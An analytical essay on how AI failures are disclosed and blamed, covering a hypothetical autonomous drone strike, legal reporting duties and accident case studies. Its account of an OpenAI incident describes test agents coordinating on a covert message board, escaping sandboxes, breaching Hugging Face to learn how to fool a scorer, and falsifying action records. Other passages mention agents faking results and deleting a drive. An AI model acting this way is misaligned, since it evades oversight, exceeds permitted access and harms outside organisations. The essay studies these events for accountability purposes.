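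His doubts also made statistical sense. Suppose an officer puts the odds of a nuclear attack on any given night at one in a million, and the system raises a false alarm on one night in a thousand. Even if the system never misses a real attack, an alarm raises those odds only 1,000-fold, to about one in a thousand. An officer who believed every alarm would be wrong nearly every time, even though false alarms are rare.

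AI can make this judgement harder. Petrov could compare the satellites with the radar because they were separate instruments. If software merges both into one assessment with a confidence score, the officer may not be able to see that they disagree. Governments say very little about how they use AI in nuclear warning. The American and Chinese presidents agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but the person making that decision can still get bad information from a machine.

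### A hypothetical strike on an allied convoy

This scenario is invented. An army fighting an invasion (the "host army") has eight autonomous attack drones on one part of the front. A friendly country has sent engineers and medics to help it. Enemy jamming is heavy, so at 02:10 a commander launches the drones with permission to attack any military truck on a 12-kilometre stretch of road until 04:00. The enemy held that road until the previous evening, but the commander's map still shows it under enemy control.

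Nine allied trucks are carrying medical supplies to a field hospital. A damaged bridge forces them onto the road. An officer enters the new route in the coalition's shared map at 02:25, but the drones are already in the air and can't receive the update. The drivers have turned off their identification beacons because the enemy homes in on radio signals. Both sides also use the same model of truck.

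At 02:47 a drone mistakes the lead truck for an enemy vehicle. The drones' rules require two others to agree, and both do. All three run the same software and are looking at similar thermal images, so whatever misled one will probably mislead the others. If each drone has a 5% chance of making this mistake, the chance that all three make it could be close to 5%, rather than the one in 8,000 (0.05³) it would be if their errors were independent.

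A brief message gets through to the operator, reporting nine enemy vehicles and three confirmations. He has 30 seconds to cancel the attack. He has received about sixty such messages this month, all correct, so he lets it go ahead. The first truck explodes at 02:49. Allied headquarters telephones within four minutes, and the operator sends the order to stop, but the jamming blocks it. Three more drones dive at the convoy before 03:00. By then 14 soldiers are dead. Because the operator tried to stop the attack and couldn't, this is a loss of control as well as a misidentification.

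**If both governments classify the strike.** The host army knows by dawn what happened and tells the ally's defence ministry. Both governments have a good reason for secrecy, because the enemy could use the details to learn how to fool the drones. They also want to keep the coalition together and avoid embarrassment. They announce that 14 soldiers have died in an attack on a convoy and that an investigation is under way. The announcement is true, but nearly everyone assumes that the enemy carried out the attack.

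The families may learn the truth some weeks later. In 2004, American troops in Afghanistan accidentally killed Pat Tillman, a former football star serving there, and the army waited about five weeks before telling his family it had been friendly fire. In the scenario, a secret inquiry finishes after seven months, and a newspaper obtains a summary a few months after that. The host army replies, truthfully, that the drones now run different software, and the story fades.

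**In one scenario, video appears within hours.** An enemy surveillance drone filmed the attack, and the footage is online by 06:00. It shows a drone circling the burning trucks and then diving at two medics carrying a stretcher. A spokesman for the host army suggests that the attacking drone was the enemy's. By noon, amateurs have matched a piece of wreckage to the host army's own model, and the spokesman has to withdraw his statement. Politicians in the ally's parliament ask who gave a machine permission to kill their soldiers. The host army grounds its autonomous drones. Two weeks later, with infantry losses rising, commanders at the front ask for the drones back.

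The footage cannot show whether a person was steering the drones, and many viewers would probably assume that nobody was. After Minab, Semafor reported that people immediately rushed to blame AI, which it considered a mistake. In the classified branch, AI's role might never come up, even though the drones, the software and the number of dead are the same.

### What would make it escalate

An ally usually wants to believe that a strike was an accident. A rival government whose troops had died in the same way would be much more suspicious, because a government that had attacked on purpose would also blame the machine. To be convincing, the country that owned the drones would have to make a sacrifice, such as grounding its whole fleet or letting the victim's experts read the drones' logs. But few armies would want a rival to learn from those logs how their drones recognise targets.

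The danger is greater if the attack is still going on. If the attacking government says it cannot recall its drones, the other side will keep losing soldiers while it waits. The victim might reasonably shoot down the drones, or it might bomb the unit that launched them, which the attacker could mistake for the start of a larger offensive. If the victim's weapons respond automatically, the two sides could exchange fire several times before either leader calls the other. Such escalation would be more likely if forces were already on alert or a government had recently promised in public to retaliate.

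Video of a strike puts pressure on a leader to respond, whereas two governments can settle a secret incident quietly. So although secrecy makes a military failure a weaker warning to the public, it may help prevent a war. It could also make war more likely by depriving the victim of the evidence that the strike was an accident.

The number of deaths doesn't determine a country's response on its own. Iran maintained that the Vincennes had attacked the airliner deliberately, but it didn't retaliate militarily against the United States, and about two weeks later it accepted a UN ceasefire in its war with Iraq. After eight years of fighting, it was in a poor position to start another war. Some historians think the shootdown helped persuade Iran's leaders to stop fighting, because they took it as a sign that the United States was entering the war against them. A stronger or less exhausted country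 might have drawn the same conclusion and fought back.

### Why the warning may be weak

Secrecy is the most obvious obstacle. At Minab it could not hide the deaths, because the school was in a city full of witnesses, but it has obscured what the software did. An American official told the Associated Press that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). According to The Straits Times, advisers to the defence secretary told staff in October that they intended to hold the investigation's report until after the midterm elections. ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026) noted that the Pentagon still had not published its conclusions by 27 November, nine months after the strike. The public has learned a good deal from leaks, but these are easier to dispute than published findings.

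The Vincennes case suggests that even a prompt official account may not settle the facts. American officials first said that the cruiser had shot down an F-14, and then that the airliner had been descending outside its normal corridor. The navy's own investigation corrected that within weeks. The admiral who had headed the joint chiefs of staff did not publicly acknowledge until 1992 that the cruiser had been inside Iranian waters.

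In wartime, people also have an enemy to be angry with, so they are probably less likely to direct their anger at the software industry. President Trump at first tried to blame Iran for hitting the school in Minab, according to Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School*. A father whose son died there told the news agency EFE that he wanted to know how a country with the best technology could have attacked a school, and that he wanted Trump to apologise and face trial.

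Gradual change makes it harder for any single event to shock people. Between late 2024 and late 2026, Ukraine went from a first robot assault to an attack by 28 robots, and the press mostly covered each step as military news. Secrecy also contributed, as the Ukrainian army did not immediately release information about the 2025 assault in which robots took prisoners. President Zelensky publicised it the following spring in a polished video intended partly to interest foreign buyers.

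Soldiers also have a strong argument for these machines, which can attack in their place. The officer who commanded the 2025 assault said, "Robots don't bleed," and his army had already lost men trying to storm the same trench. A voter whose son might be in the next assault could see film of a robot attack and want more robots. The argument would be much weaker for a drone that killed its own side's medics, although commanders could still say, perhaps correctly, that drones had saved more of their own soldiers than they had killed.

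A failure can also become a reason to buy more AI. After Minab, US Central Command tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). That may be a good idea, since software that checked the target list against a public map might well have flagged the school. But it doesn't suggest a decision to slow down, and the number of Maven users doubled in the same year. The measures before Congress that The Straits Times described would make the Pentagon hand over its report but would not limit targeting software. A rival watching this might conclude that it needed its own Maven, and some accidents do speed up arms races in that way.

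### The case for a stronger reaction

Footage of an armed machine killing the wrong people could still shock the public more than a blackout. A blackout leaves little to film beyond dark streets and queues, and viewers need an engineer to tell them that AI was involved. The convoy video would show the machine attacking its victims. Those victims are allied medics, so supporters of the war can't dismiss them as the enemy. Researchers have tested how people assign blame for autonomous weapons, and Semafor wrote that the reaction to Minab showed people will view deaths caused by automation differently from those caused by humans, even if automated weapons are safer overall.

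Reactions to police robots suggest that the setting matters too. In November 2022, San Francisco's legislators voted to let police use remotely controlled robots to kill people in extreme circumstances. They reversed the decision a week later after protests, although no robot had hurt anyone there. But when Dallas police used a robot carrying explosives in 2016 to kill a gunman who had murdered five officers, no comparable national restriction followed. Many people apparently accepted the robot's use because of whom it killed.

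Footage from Ukraine is consistent with that. In July 2026 a Ukrainian regiment released film of ground robots firing heavy machine guns at Russian positions. Antena 3 reported the regiment's claim that intercepted radio messages showed the Russians did not realise robots were shooting at them. This is close to what decades of films about killer robots have made people fear, but the targets were enemy soldiers and people were controlling the machines. There seems to be no widely seen footage yet of an autonomous weapon killing people its own country's public regards as friends. The Minab strike killed far more people than the imagined convoy attack, but there was no equivalent image of AI at work because the software was used on screens inside a military headquarters.

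## How a failure becomes public knowledge

The public notices a blackout at once, but may not learn for months that software shut down the wrong power stations. When AI agents break into a company's computers, outsiders may notice nothing. The disclosure lag, the time between an incident and when the public learns of it, then depends on who finds out and whether they make it public.

### Who finds out first

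The developer is usually best placed to discover a failure first, because it holds the logs and often the model's written reasoning. It also has a lot to lose from publicity. OpenAI's executives were preparing for a possible stock market listing when its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, according to Republic World's *OpenAI Misses Week‑Long Breach as Rogue AI Agent Hacks Company Systems*, which carried Reuters' reporting. Still, a developer that expects the failure to become public anyway may do better to disclose it first.

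A victim often sees the damage without knowing its cause. A company may want to keep quiet to avoid looking careless, but it may need to tell customers to change their passwords. Some victims also use disclosure to make a point. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explained that commercial AI models had refused to analyse the attack, so staff had used an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Hugging Face's business is hosting such models. A private user has fewer such concerns. In late 2025 a user of Google's coding tool Antigravity complained on Reddit that its agent had wiped an entire drive when asked to clear a cache.

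Outside evaluators build their reputations by publishing what they find, but they usually need the developer's permission to see anything. Governments may hear early from a victim but say nothing, to protect an investigation. The FBI declined to comment on the Hugging Face breach. A government can also be the victim. ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* reports that an OpenAI agent hacked an Australian national healthcare database while doing research, which became known in September 2026.

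Journalists mostly depend on insiders. The Financial Times revealed Amazon's Kiro outage to the public in February 2026. In March, the technology site The Information reported that an AI agent at Meta had posted advice on an internal forum without its user's approval. An engineer followed the advice and exposed sensitive data to unauthorised colleagues for nearly two hours. Reporters gain from publishing quickly, and the company, which knows more than they do, can dispute a story without saying what is wrong with it. When Reuters described OpenAI's slow discovery of the July breach, a company spokeswoman said there were "several inaccuracies" but did not respond when asked what they were.

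### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran the models as agents in isolated virtual computers called sandboxes, and switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

The trouble had started two months earlier, during training. On 12 May an agent that lacked a file it needed left a note on a shared internal server asking other agents for help. Other agents found the server and began using it as a message board. According to OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, an internal team noticed some of this activity, and some forbidden internet access, in late May. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced the alert to an ExploitGym test, and on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop.

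On 4 July the agents used the server so heavily that it crashed. Staff discovered that agents had gained administrator control, and they rebuilt the server, which happened to erase the message board. The tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI later acknowledged that the leaders handling the incident had not understood that the agents were talking to one another.

Within about a day, agents had set up a new message board and reached the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, ran their own code on dozens of its servers, and obtained passwords and a limited amount of internal data.

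Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion, then announced it on 16 July. It said that an autonomous AI agent system had run the attack from start to finish, but that it did not know which model the system used. It also reported the attack to law enforcement. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI discovered its part in the attack only because the agents had also attacked OpenAI's network, where their activity set off an alert on 19 July. Staff searched files that the agents had stored elsewhere, found Hugging Face passwords in them, and contacted Hugging Face again on 20 July. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those passwords after the attack, and that its own investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

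If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have taken much longer to find out. The match also needed records from both companies. Hugging Face could show that someone had used its passwords, and OpenAI could show who had collected them.

### What the first accounts got wrong

Hugging Face first guessed that the attackers had either tricked a commercial model into helping them or used an unrestricted open-weight one. It had no reason to suspect a safety test at a large AI company.

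On 21 July OpenAI (2026) described the more capable of the two models involved as "pre-release". A week later it said that this model was an internal research prototype never intended for release, and that the agents had also used other people's accounts on four further services. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that the two companies had described materially different routes into Hugging Face's systems, and that OpenAI had not said what data the agents reached or how long they had access.

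The early reports also understated the number of agents involved. Many referred to "an agent". According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), people had previously believed that one or two were responsible.

The commonly reported motive was also misleading. On 29 July, Fortune (2026) wrote that the models had been looking in Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the ExploitGym tests, and OpenAI had said much the same in its first statement. But by the time of the attack, the agents could already produce the answers without solving the problems. They believed an automated scorer would check how they had got each answer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their results.

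Most of these errors have innocent explanations. Each company could see only its own half of the attack at first, and Hugging Face alone had more than 17,000 recorded events to read. But developers also choose what to disclose. OpenAI first said that its security team had discovered the activity internally, which was true of the alert on 19 July. It did not mention the signs staff had seen in May, June and early July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) covered those only after OpenAI had published its technical report. Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) noted that even this report left out the exact instructions OpenAI had given the agents.

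The report's account of May was incomplete too. It described an agent using someone else's Hugging Face credential on 13 May to look for a file. In September an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found evidence that agents had taken over two accounts and probed the site for weaknesses, starting the same day (The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*). He and others who reviewed the evidence found no sign that the probing had led to a breach. OpenAI replied that it had disclosed the 13 May event and privately notified Hugging Face of the activity he found.

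### The independent review

OpenAI invited two outside organisations to examine the agents' behaviour: METR, which tests AI agents, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Three of their researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), published the results in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on the same day as OpenAI's report. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of these agents went on to attack Hugging Face. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on the internal prototype and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI had released.

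Many of the agents had tasks they couldn't complete in the intended way. They divided the work among themselves, and one agent assigned jobs to hundreds of others. Some knowingly risked failing their own task to gather information for the group. Agents recognised that the attack was outside their instructions and unethical, but joined because they thought it would help their "peers". They also experimented with falsifying the records of their actions. In the cases the researchers saw, the agents were trying to deceive the automated scorer and weren't thinking about humans.

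The review corrected the public account of the agents' motive rather than simply endorsing OpenAI's version. OpenAI's own report, published the same day, still described the agents as trying to cheat by finding solutions online, although OpenAI's summary of it also discussed their fixation on the scorer. But the reviewers had only six days at OpenAI and looked mostly at 7 to 13 July. Their agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of its own investigation. OpenAI could remove any non-public information, and it did remove some details of how the prototype was trained, though the reviewers said they had marked any cut that mattered to their conclusions. They took no payment, but OpenAI provided the computing they used, which they valued at roughly $400,000.

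The reviewers could not run the prototype themselves. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long or close to it. This was far too much to read unaided, so they relied heavily on agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. The reviewers reported that these agents had made errors, and that deliberate deception by them could not be ruled out. The approximate counts are probably sound, because the reviewers traced sampled messages back to the agents that wrote them, but the reviewers' descriptions of those agents' goals are less certain.

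### How long disclosure took

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models (Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model) had broken into three organisations. The break-ins happened during misconfigured security tests dating back to April, according to the Anadolu Agency. OpenAI's announcement may have prompted Anthropic to check its own records, or made it easier to admit what it found.

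The table counts each lag from the first day of the event.

| Event | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the public knew | Disclosure lag | Who disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outage caused by Amazon's Kiro | December 2025 | Probably the same day | February 2026 | About two months | Financial Times |
| Data exposure at Meta | March 2026 | Probably the same day | March 2026 | About a week | The Information |
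| Three organisations breached by Anthropic's models | From April 2026 | By 30 July | 30 July | Three to four months for the earliest | Anthropic |
| OpenAI agent's use of a Hugging Face credential | 13 May | By 26 August | 26 August | 105 days | OpenAI |
| Use of accounts on four other services | From about 9 July | From 20 July | 28 July | About 19 days | OpenAI |
| Hugging Face breach | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July (the breach); 21 July (OpenAI's role) | 5 days; 10 days | Hugging Face; OpenAI |

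The public heard about the Hugging Face breach unusually quickly because the victim noticed the attack and announced it. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack to connect it to its own agents and one more day to say so, so better monitoring would have saved more time than faster disclosure. By contrast, Amazon probably noticed its outage at once, but the public heard about it from a newspaper two months later.

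A larger collection, from the security company Manifold, gives a similar picture. It lists 59 publicly reported cases between July 2025 and September 2026 in which agents did harm that their operators had not intended. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* gives the median time from an agent's first action to disclosure as 70 days. Only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the root cause, and 12% gave the exact model and version. Manifold sells protection against such incidents, which gives it a reason to find many of them but does not obviously bias the dates.

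### The cases nobody has disclosed

The median of 70 days is probably too low, because the list contains only cases that someone has already disclosed. The list closed on 30 October, so it could include an incident from mid-September only if someone disclosed it within about six weeks.

Undisclosed incidents could raise the median lag substantially. With 59 cases, the median is the 30th-shortest lag. If there were 20 more incidents from the same period that nobody had disclosed, and each took longer to come out than any on the list, the median of all 79 would be the 40th-shortest lag, well above the 30th. With 60 or more such incidents, the median case would itself be one the public hasn't heard of.

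Nobody knows how many of these failures have occurred. METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder. ITPro mentions that OpenAI and Anthropic could be investigating tens of thousands of breaches, though this is only a possibility and many of the breaches might be trivial. If 1% of 10,000 such cases were serious, that would still be 100, more than Manifold's whole list contains.

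At least some developers do not know about all the incidents their own agents cause. Two people told Reuters that OpenAI employees learned of their agents' malicious activity on the software package repository RubyGems only after an AI safety group called the Nightingale Collective had found it. OpenAI has acknowledged several incidents only after outsiders reported them. Unpublished cases therefore probably include a disproportionate number in which the agent left no obvious damage or the victim did not realise that an AI was responsible. Anyone judging from published cases alone would tend to overestimate how often victims catch these agents.

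### What the law requires

A reporting deadline can shorten the delay after a developer discovers an incident, but does little about the time it takes to discover one. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since January 2026 to companies that train the most capable models. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The act covers four kinds of incident:

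- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or alters or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. Catastrophic here means, roughly, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, from a single incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
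- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The July breach was a loss of control, but it injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so only the fourth category might apply. The agents got round OpenAI's controls, but exploiting a flaw in a server is not obviously deception, and the falsified records were meant for an automated scorer. OpenAI could argue that this was cheating in a test. A regulator could answer that the scorer was part of OpenAI's monitoring, that ExploitGym was designed to bring out hacking skills rather than deception, and that hundreds of agents attacking a real company showed a higher risk. The regulator's argument seems slightly stronger, but a company acting in good faith could have decided that it had no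 duty to report.

New York's RAISE Act, which gives large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, takes effect on 1 January 2027, too late to cover the July breach. The bill legislators passed in 2025 would have covered a model acting autonomously without a user's request, or a critical failure of controls, if either was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The July breach fits that description well. Later amendments brought the act close to California's definitions, so a similar breach in 2027 would raise the same doubt about deception.

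Under the EU AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets deadlines of two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harms. The July breach looks most like the five-day category. But the act mainly regulates models that companies sell or supply in the EU, and OpenAI had never put the prototype on the market. The case for a duty to report is stronger for GPT-5.6 Sol, but that model ran only about 5% of the agents. The European Commission couldn't fine developers over these duties until 2 August 2026.

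If all three rules had applied, counting from OpenAI's discovery on 20 July, the deadlines would have been 23 July in New York, 25 July in the EU and 4 August in California. OpenAI made its public statement on 21 July, before any of them. Each deadline would have run from the discovery rather than the breach, so a developer with poor monitoring gets more time after a breach to report it. A regulator might argue that OpenAI had discovered a reportable problem earlier, when its staff saw agents communicating in May or found that the agents had taken over a server on 5 July.

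These laws also require developers to inform officials, who need not inform the public. California exempts the reports from its public records law and will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027. Confidentiality may encourage companies to report more, but it means that a developer could meet every legal deadline and the public could still not learn of the incident for years.

These rules would only partly cover the failures imagined in the previous two sections. The EU act has a separate reporting duty for high-risk systems, which could include an agent that runs a power grid, but legislators have postponed the high-risk rules until at least December 2027. The act does not cover AI used exclusively for military purposes. California's act would apply to the blackout only if the agent ran on a frontier model and the failure met one of the four definitions. Because the agent stopped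 when the supervisor suspended it, even deaths in the blackout might not count as resulting from a loss of control.

Older laws fill some of the gaps. European data protection law generally gives an organisation 72 hours to tell a regulator about a breach of personal data. Companies listed on American stock exchanges must publicly disclose a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, but neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face was listed in July. METR has proposed that developers systematically track incidents like this one. It has also proposed that independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with enough access to run the models involved and analyse their training data. METR's own reviewers at OpenAI could not run the prototype or analyse its training data.

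## Who gets the blame

People who ask whether AI was to blame for an accident may want to know what caused the harm, who behaved badly, or who should pay. These questions have different answers in the imagined blackout.

The simplest legal test of a cause is whether the harm would have happened without it. By that test, the blackout had many causes, including the frozen weather feed, the agent's schedule, the hot day and the grid operator's earlier decision to stop having engineers approve schedules. But only someone who could and should have prevented the harm can be morally at fault, which rules out the heat. Who pays depends on law and contracts. If the weather company's contract limited its liability to a year's fees, the grid operator would have to cover most of the losses, and it might then recover the money from customers who had done nothing wrong.

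A company can answer one of these questions and appear to have answered another. When Palantir denied that it was responsible for catching the stale intelligence behind the Minab school strike, it addressed whether it was at fault, but not what caused the deaths.

### Seven candidates

People could blame at least seven parties for an AI accident. For each party, the table gives the story someone could tell to blame it and the evidence they could cite in the case of the blackout.

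| Candidate | The story | Support for it in the blackout |
|---|---|---|
| Operator (the person at the controls) | Someone wasn't paying attention | The dispatcher took no action when a crew reported a low power line |
| Deploying organisation | Managers cut corners | The grid operator dropped human approval of schedules |
| Developer | The product was defective | The agent did not notice that its temperatures were a day old |
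| Contractor | A supplier let everyone down | The weather company's feed froze |
| Regulator | Officials were asleep | No official stopped the grid operator from dropping human approval |
| Foreign enemy | We are under attack | Everything failed within minutes, and nobody could explain why |
| The AI itself | The machine went rogue | The agent shut down two gas stations without anyone asking it to |

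Only the story that blames an enemy is plainly false, so people won't be able to identify a single culprit from the facts. The first story to spread may be the one with the most accessible evidence. A radio station could broadcast the phone recording of the dispatcher's mistake, but perhaps only the developer can interpret the log of the agent's mistake.

### The nearest human

When an automated system fails, the human closest to it often takes the blame despite having had little control over it. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish called this a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the human protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the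 autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, who had little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, stalled the aircraft. Much of the public discussion focused on the pilots' errors.

A person is a crumple zone only if they get more blame than their control over the outcome warrants. A drunk driver who takes all the blame for a crash is not one. A fair test is whether an ordinarily careful person in the same position, with the same information and time to react, would have prevented the harm.

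In *The Blame Game* (2011), the political scientist Christopher Hood explained how organisations try to avoid blame. Hood argued that people blame someone when they see a harm as avoidable and hold that person responsible for it, so an organisation can dispute either point. He divided the methods into three groups. An organisation can try to change how people see events, for instance by offering an excuse or changing the subject. It can arrange in advance for someone else, often a contractor, to hold the formal responsibility. Or it can choose policies that are easy to defend later, even if they do little good.

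AI companies can use all three of Hood's methods. The second already appears in contracts. *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), by the law firm Dickinson Wright, describes one large AI provider's updated terms, which make a business customer "solely responsible" if the provider's AI makes a mistake. A rule that a person must approve every output may be an example of the third. If that person is too rushed to check properly, the rule may catch few errors, but it guarantees that a person's name is on record. Requiring human approval also looks like ordinary prudence, so an organisation following Hood's third method can create Elish's crumple zone without meaning to.

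### Uber in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her, and each time it discarded its record of her movement. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a marked crosswalk. Uber had also disabled the car's built-in emergency braking during automated driving. To avoid reacting to false alarms, it had added a one-second delay before its own system braked hard.

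The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been streaming a television programme on her phone and looked up about a second before the collision. Federal investigators named her distraction as the probable cause. They listed Uber's poor safety culture, Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did as contributing factors. Some months earlier, Uber had reduced the crew of its test cars from two people to one.

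Investigators attributed Herzberg's death to several parties, but only the driver, Vasquez, was convicted. She was charged with negligent homicide, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. A county prosecutor decided in 2019 that there was no basis for criminal charges against Uber, which had settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash for an undisclosed sum.

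Vasquez is only a partial example of a moral crumple zone. The investigators thought an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg, so Vasquez had more control than Elish's definition suggests. But automation bias affects safety drivers too, and Uber did little to check whether its drivers were watching the road. The concept describes who was punished better than it explains what caused the crash.

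### Cruise in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which hit her and stopped. The Cruise car then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

A fleeing human driver had started the accident, so Cruise might have escaped most of the blame. But its early public statements did not mention that its car had dragged the pedestrian. The next day, its staff showed officials video of the crash, sometimes over a poor connection, and did not point out the dragging. A law firm hired by Cruise criticised its leaders and their hostile attitude to regulators, but did not find that they had intended to deceive regulators. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the cars were unsafe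 and that the company had misrepresented information about them. The chief executive resigned, and Cruise laid off about a quarter of its staff. General Motors, its owner, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024 after investing more than $10 billion.

Cruise paid about $2.1 million in penalties to three authorities over its incomplete reports of the crash, and reportedly paid the pedestrian between $8 million and $12 million. The common claim that the concealment hurt Cruise more than the crash is therefore true only if one counts the lost permits and trust. The business was also losing a great deal of money before the accident. Even so, if Cruise had mentioned the dragging on the first day, it would probably have faced a shorter suspension, and its leaders might have kept their jobs.

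### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Both had MCAS, conventional (non-AI) flight-control software that could push the nose down repeatedly because of a single faulty sensor. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals.

After the first 737 MAX crash, Boeing pointed pilots to an existing emergency procedure and drew attention to the airline's maintenance and the crew's actions. Indonesian investigators later gave this some support, listing nine contributing factors that included a wrongly calibrated sensor, the crew's handling of the emergency and Boeing's design. The MAX kept flying. The second crash made it much harder to believe that pilots had failed twice for unrelated reasons, and regulators around the world grounded the MAX within days.

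In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had conspired to defraud its regulator. About $1.8 billion was compensation for airlines, and $500 million went to a fund for the victims' families. Prosecutors attributed the deception to two of the company's technical pilots. They charged one of them, and a jury acquitted him. No senior executive faced charges, so even after attention had shifted from the flight crews to Boeing, only employees well below the top risked prison.

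The case suggests that a moral crumple zone, where a human operator takes the blame for an automated system's failure, may not last beyond a second, similar accident. An AI agent running at hundreds of sites could cause that second accident within days.

### How people divide blame in experiments

The best-known experiments concern cars that a human and a machine drive together. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and six colleagues (2020) asked Americans to read about a car that had killed a pedestrian. One driver, human or machine, drove while the other monitored and could intervene. Participants rated each driver's blame from 0 to 100, and in the early studies they also rated how much each had caused the death.

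When only one driver made a mistake, participants put most of the blame on that driver, whether it was a human or a machine. When both made mistakes, participants blamed the human more. The gap was about 17 points in the first two studies, which recruited participants from an online work platform, and 11 points in a smaller online sample that read realistic newspaper articles. But when the polling company YouGov showed the articles to a nationally representative sample of 2,000 people, the gap fell to 2.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.9 to 4.3. This gap was small, though it ran in the same direction in most demographic groups.

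The first study's comparison of human and machine co-drivers is more relevant to AI policy. Participants gave a machine about 68 points when its co-driver was also a machine, but only 53 to 57 when its co-driver was human, although the machine had behaved in exactly the same way. The presence of a fallible human therefore reduced the blame on the machine, as Elish would expect. An earlier version of the paper, *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018), found that people also gave about 30 points to passengers in fully automated cars, who had no control at all.

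A court can't fine software, so someone else has to take any share of the blame that people place on an AI. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), 199 Americans acted as jurors. Each judged two accidents involving generative AI, such as an assistant that deleted a business's files, and divided the fault among the victim, the company deploying the AI, the AI's user and the AI itself. Of the 190 participants in the main analysis, 36% assigned some fault to the AI in at least one case. The researchers then told everyone that an AI system could not legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

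Three participants first assigned the same shares of fault in one case, with 10% to the victim, 40% to the deploying company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. One then moved the AI's whole share to the company. Another scaled up the other three shares roughly in proportion. The third raised the victim's share to 25% and the user's to 45%, and cut the company's to 30%. Some of the AI's fault "leaked" to the victim or user in 73% of the 97 relevant answers if the company should absorb all of it, but the figure is 27% if proportional scaling is the right comparison.

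The lower figure is safer to use, because scaling up doesn't require any change of view about the humans. Even that figure may be too high, because some people change their answers for no particular reason, and there was no comparison group that answered the same question twice. The leakage still matters for victims, because in the few American jurisdictions that keep the rule of contributory negligence, a victim whom the jury finds even slightly at fault can lose all compensation.

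Other studies appear to contradict the result on shared-control cars. Nguyen and colleagues cite Franklin and colleagues, who found that people blamed automated drivers more than human ones across the situations tested. In *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026), Li and colleagues found that people held manufacturers and the government more responsible when an autonomous vehicle caused a crash than when a human driver did. The results conflict partly because Awad and Levine compared a human and a machine within the same crash, whereas Li and colleagues compared crashes caused by autonomous vehicles with crashes caused by human drivers. A person can blame a safety driver more than the car and still blame the manufacturer more than they would if the car had no automation.

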